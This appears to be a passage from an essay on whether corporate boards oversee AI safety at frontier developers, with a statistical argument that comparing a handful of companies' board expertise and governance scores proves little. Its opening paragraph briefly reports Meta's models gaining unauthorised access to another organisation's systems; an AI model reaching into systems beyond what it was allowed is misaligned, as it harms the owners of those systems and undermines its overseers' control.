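There seems to be no public account of Meta's board, or the board responsible for xAI, delaying a model or overruling management on AI safety. Both companies have given their boards occasion to do so. Not For Private Gain notes that Meta's models also gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems after the company left them in an environment that wasn't properly sealed off. xAI released Grok 4 without the safety documents its policy had led people to expect.

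No intervention by Meta's or SpaceX's board is publicly known. This could be because the boards lack specialists, but Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also control their companies' votes, so a director who wanted to stop a release would be opposing the person who can replace her. The boards may also have intervened in private. Until Kolter testified, people outside OpenAI had no confirmation that its committee had formally requested any delays.

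### Why comparing companies settles little

Suppose researchers gave six AI companies a score for the safety expertise of their boards and another for the safety of their decisions. Even if expertise had no effect, the two scores would often appear related by chance. By the usual 5% standard, the correlation counts as significant only if it is larger than

2.776 / √(4 + 2.776²) ≈ 0.81

The 4 is the number of companies minus two, and 2.776 is the corresponding cut-off from a standard statistical table. Correlations that large are rare in research on boards. If the true correlation were 0.5, a strong effect, a study of six companies would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting it. A measured correlation of 0.5 would be statistically significant only in a study of about 16 or more companies, and there aren't that many frontier developers.

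A correlation that passes the test may not mean much either. The risk-governance scores from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* can be set beside the number of AI safety researchers on five of the boards around the same time:

| Company | AI safety researchers on the board | Risk governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 49% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 35% |
| Microsoft | 0 | 25% |
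| Meta | 0 | 15% |
| Alphabet | 0 | 12% |

The correlation between safety researchers on the board and better governance is 0.89, just above the 0.88 needed for statistical significance with five companies. But this result depends on counting Anthropic's Dario Amodei as a safety researcher, which is debatable because he has spent much of his career building models. If he isn't counted, the correlation falls to 0.29.

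Even the higher figure wouldn't show that safety researchers on the board improved anything. People worried about AI founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, and such people are more likely both to write detailed safety policies and to want safety researchers on the board.

Studying one company over time avoids some of these problems, but it requires knowing what the directors discussed, and board minutes are normally secret. The public learned about Blue Bell's minutes and Kolter's two delays through lawsuits, which people usually file after something has gone wrong. Outsiders therefore usually can't distinguish a committee that quietly persuaded managers to fix a model from one that never asked.
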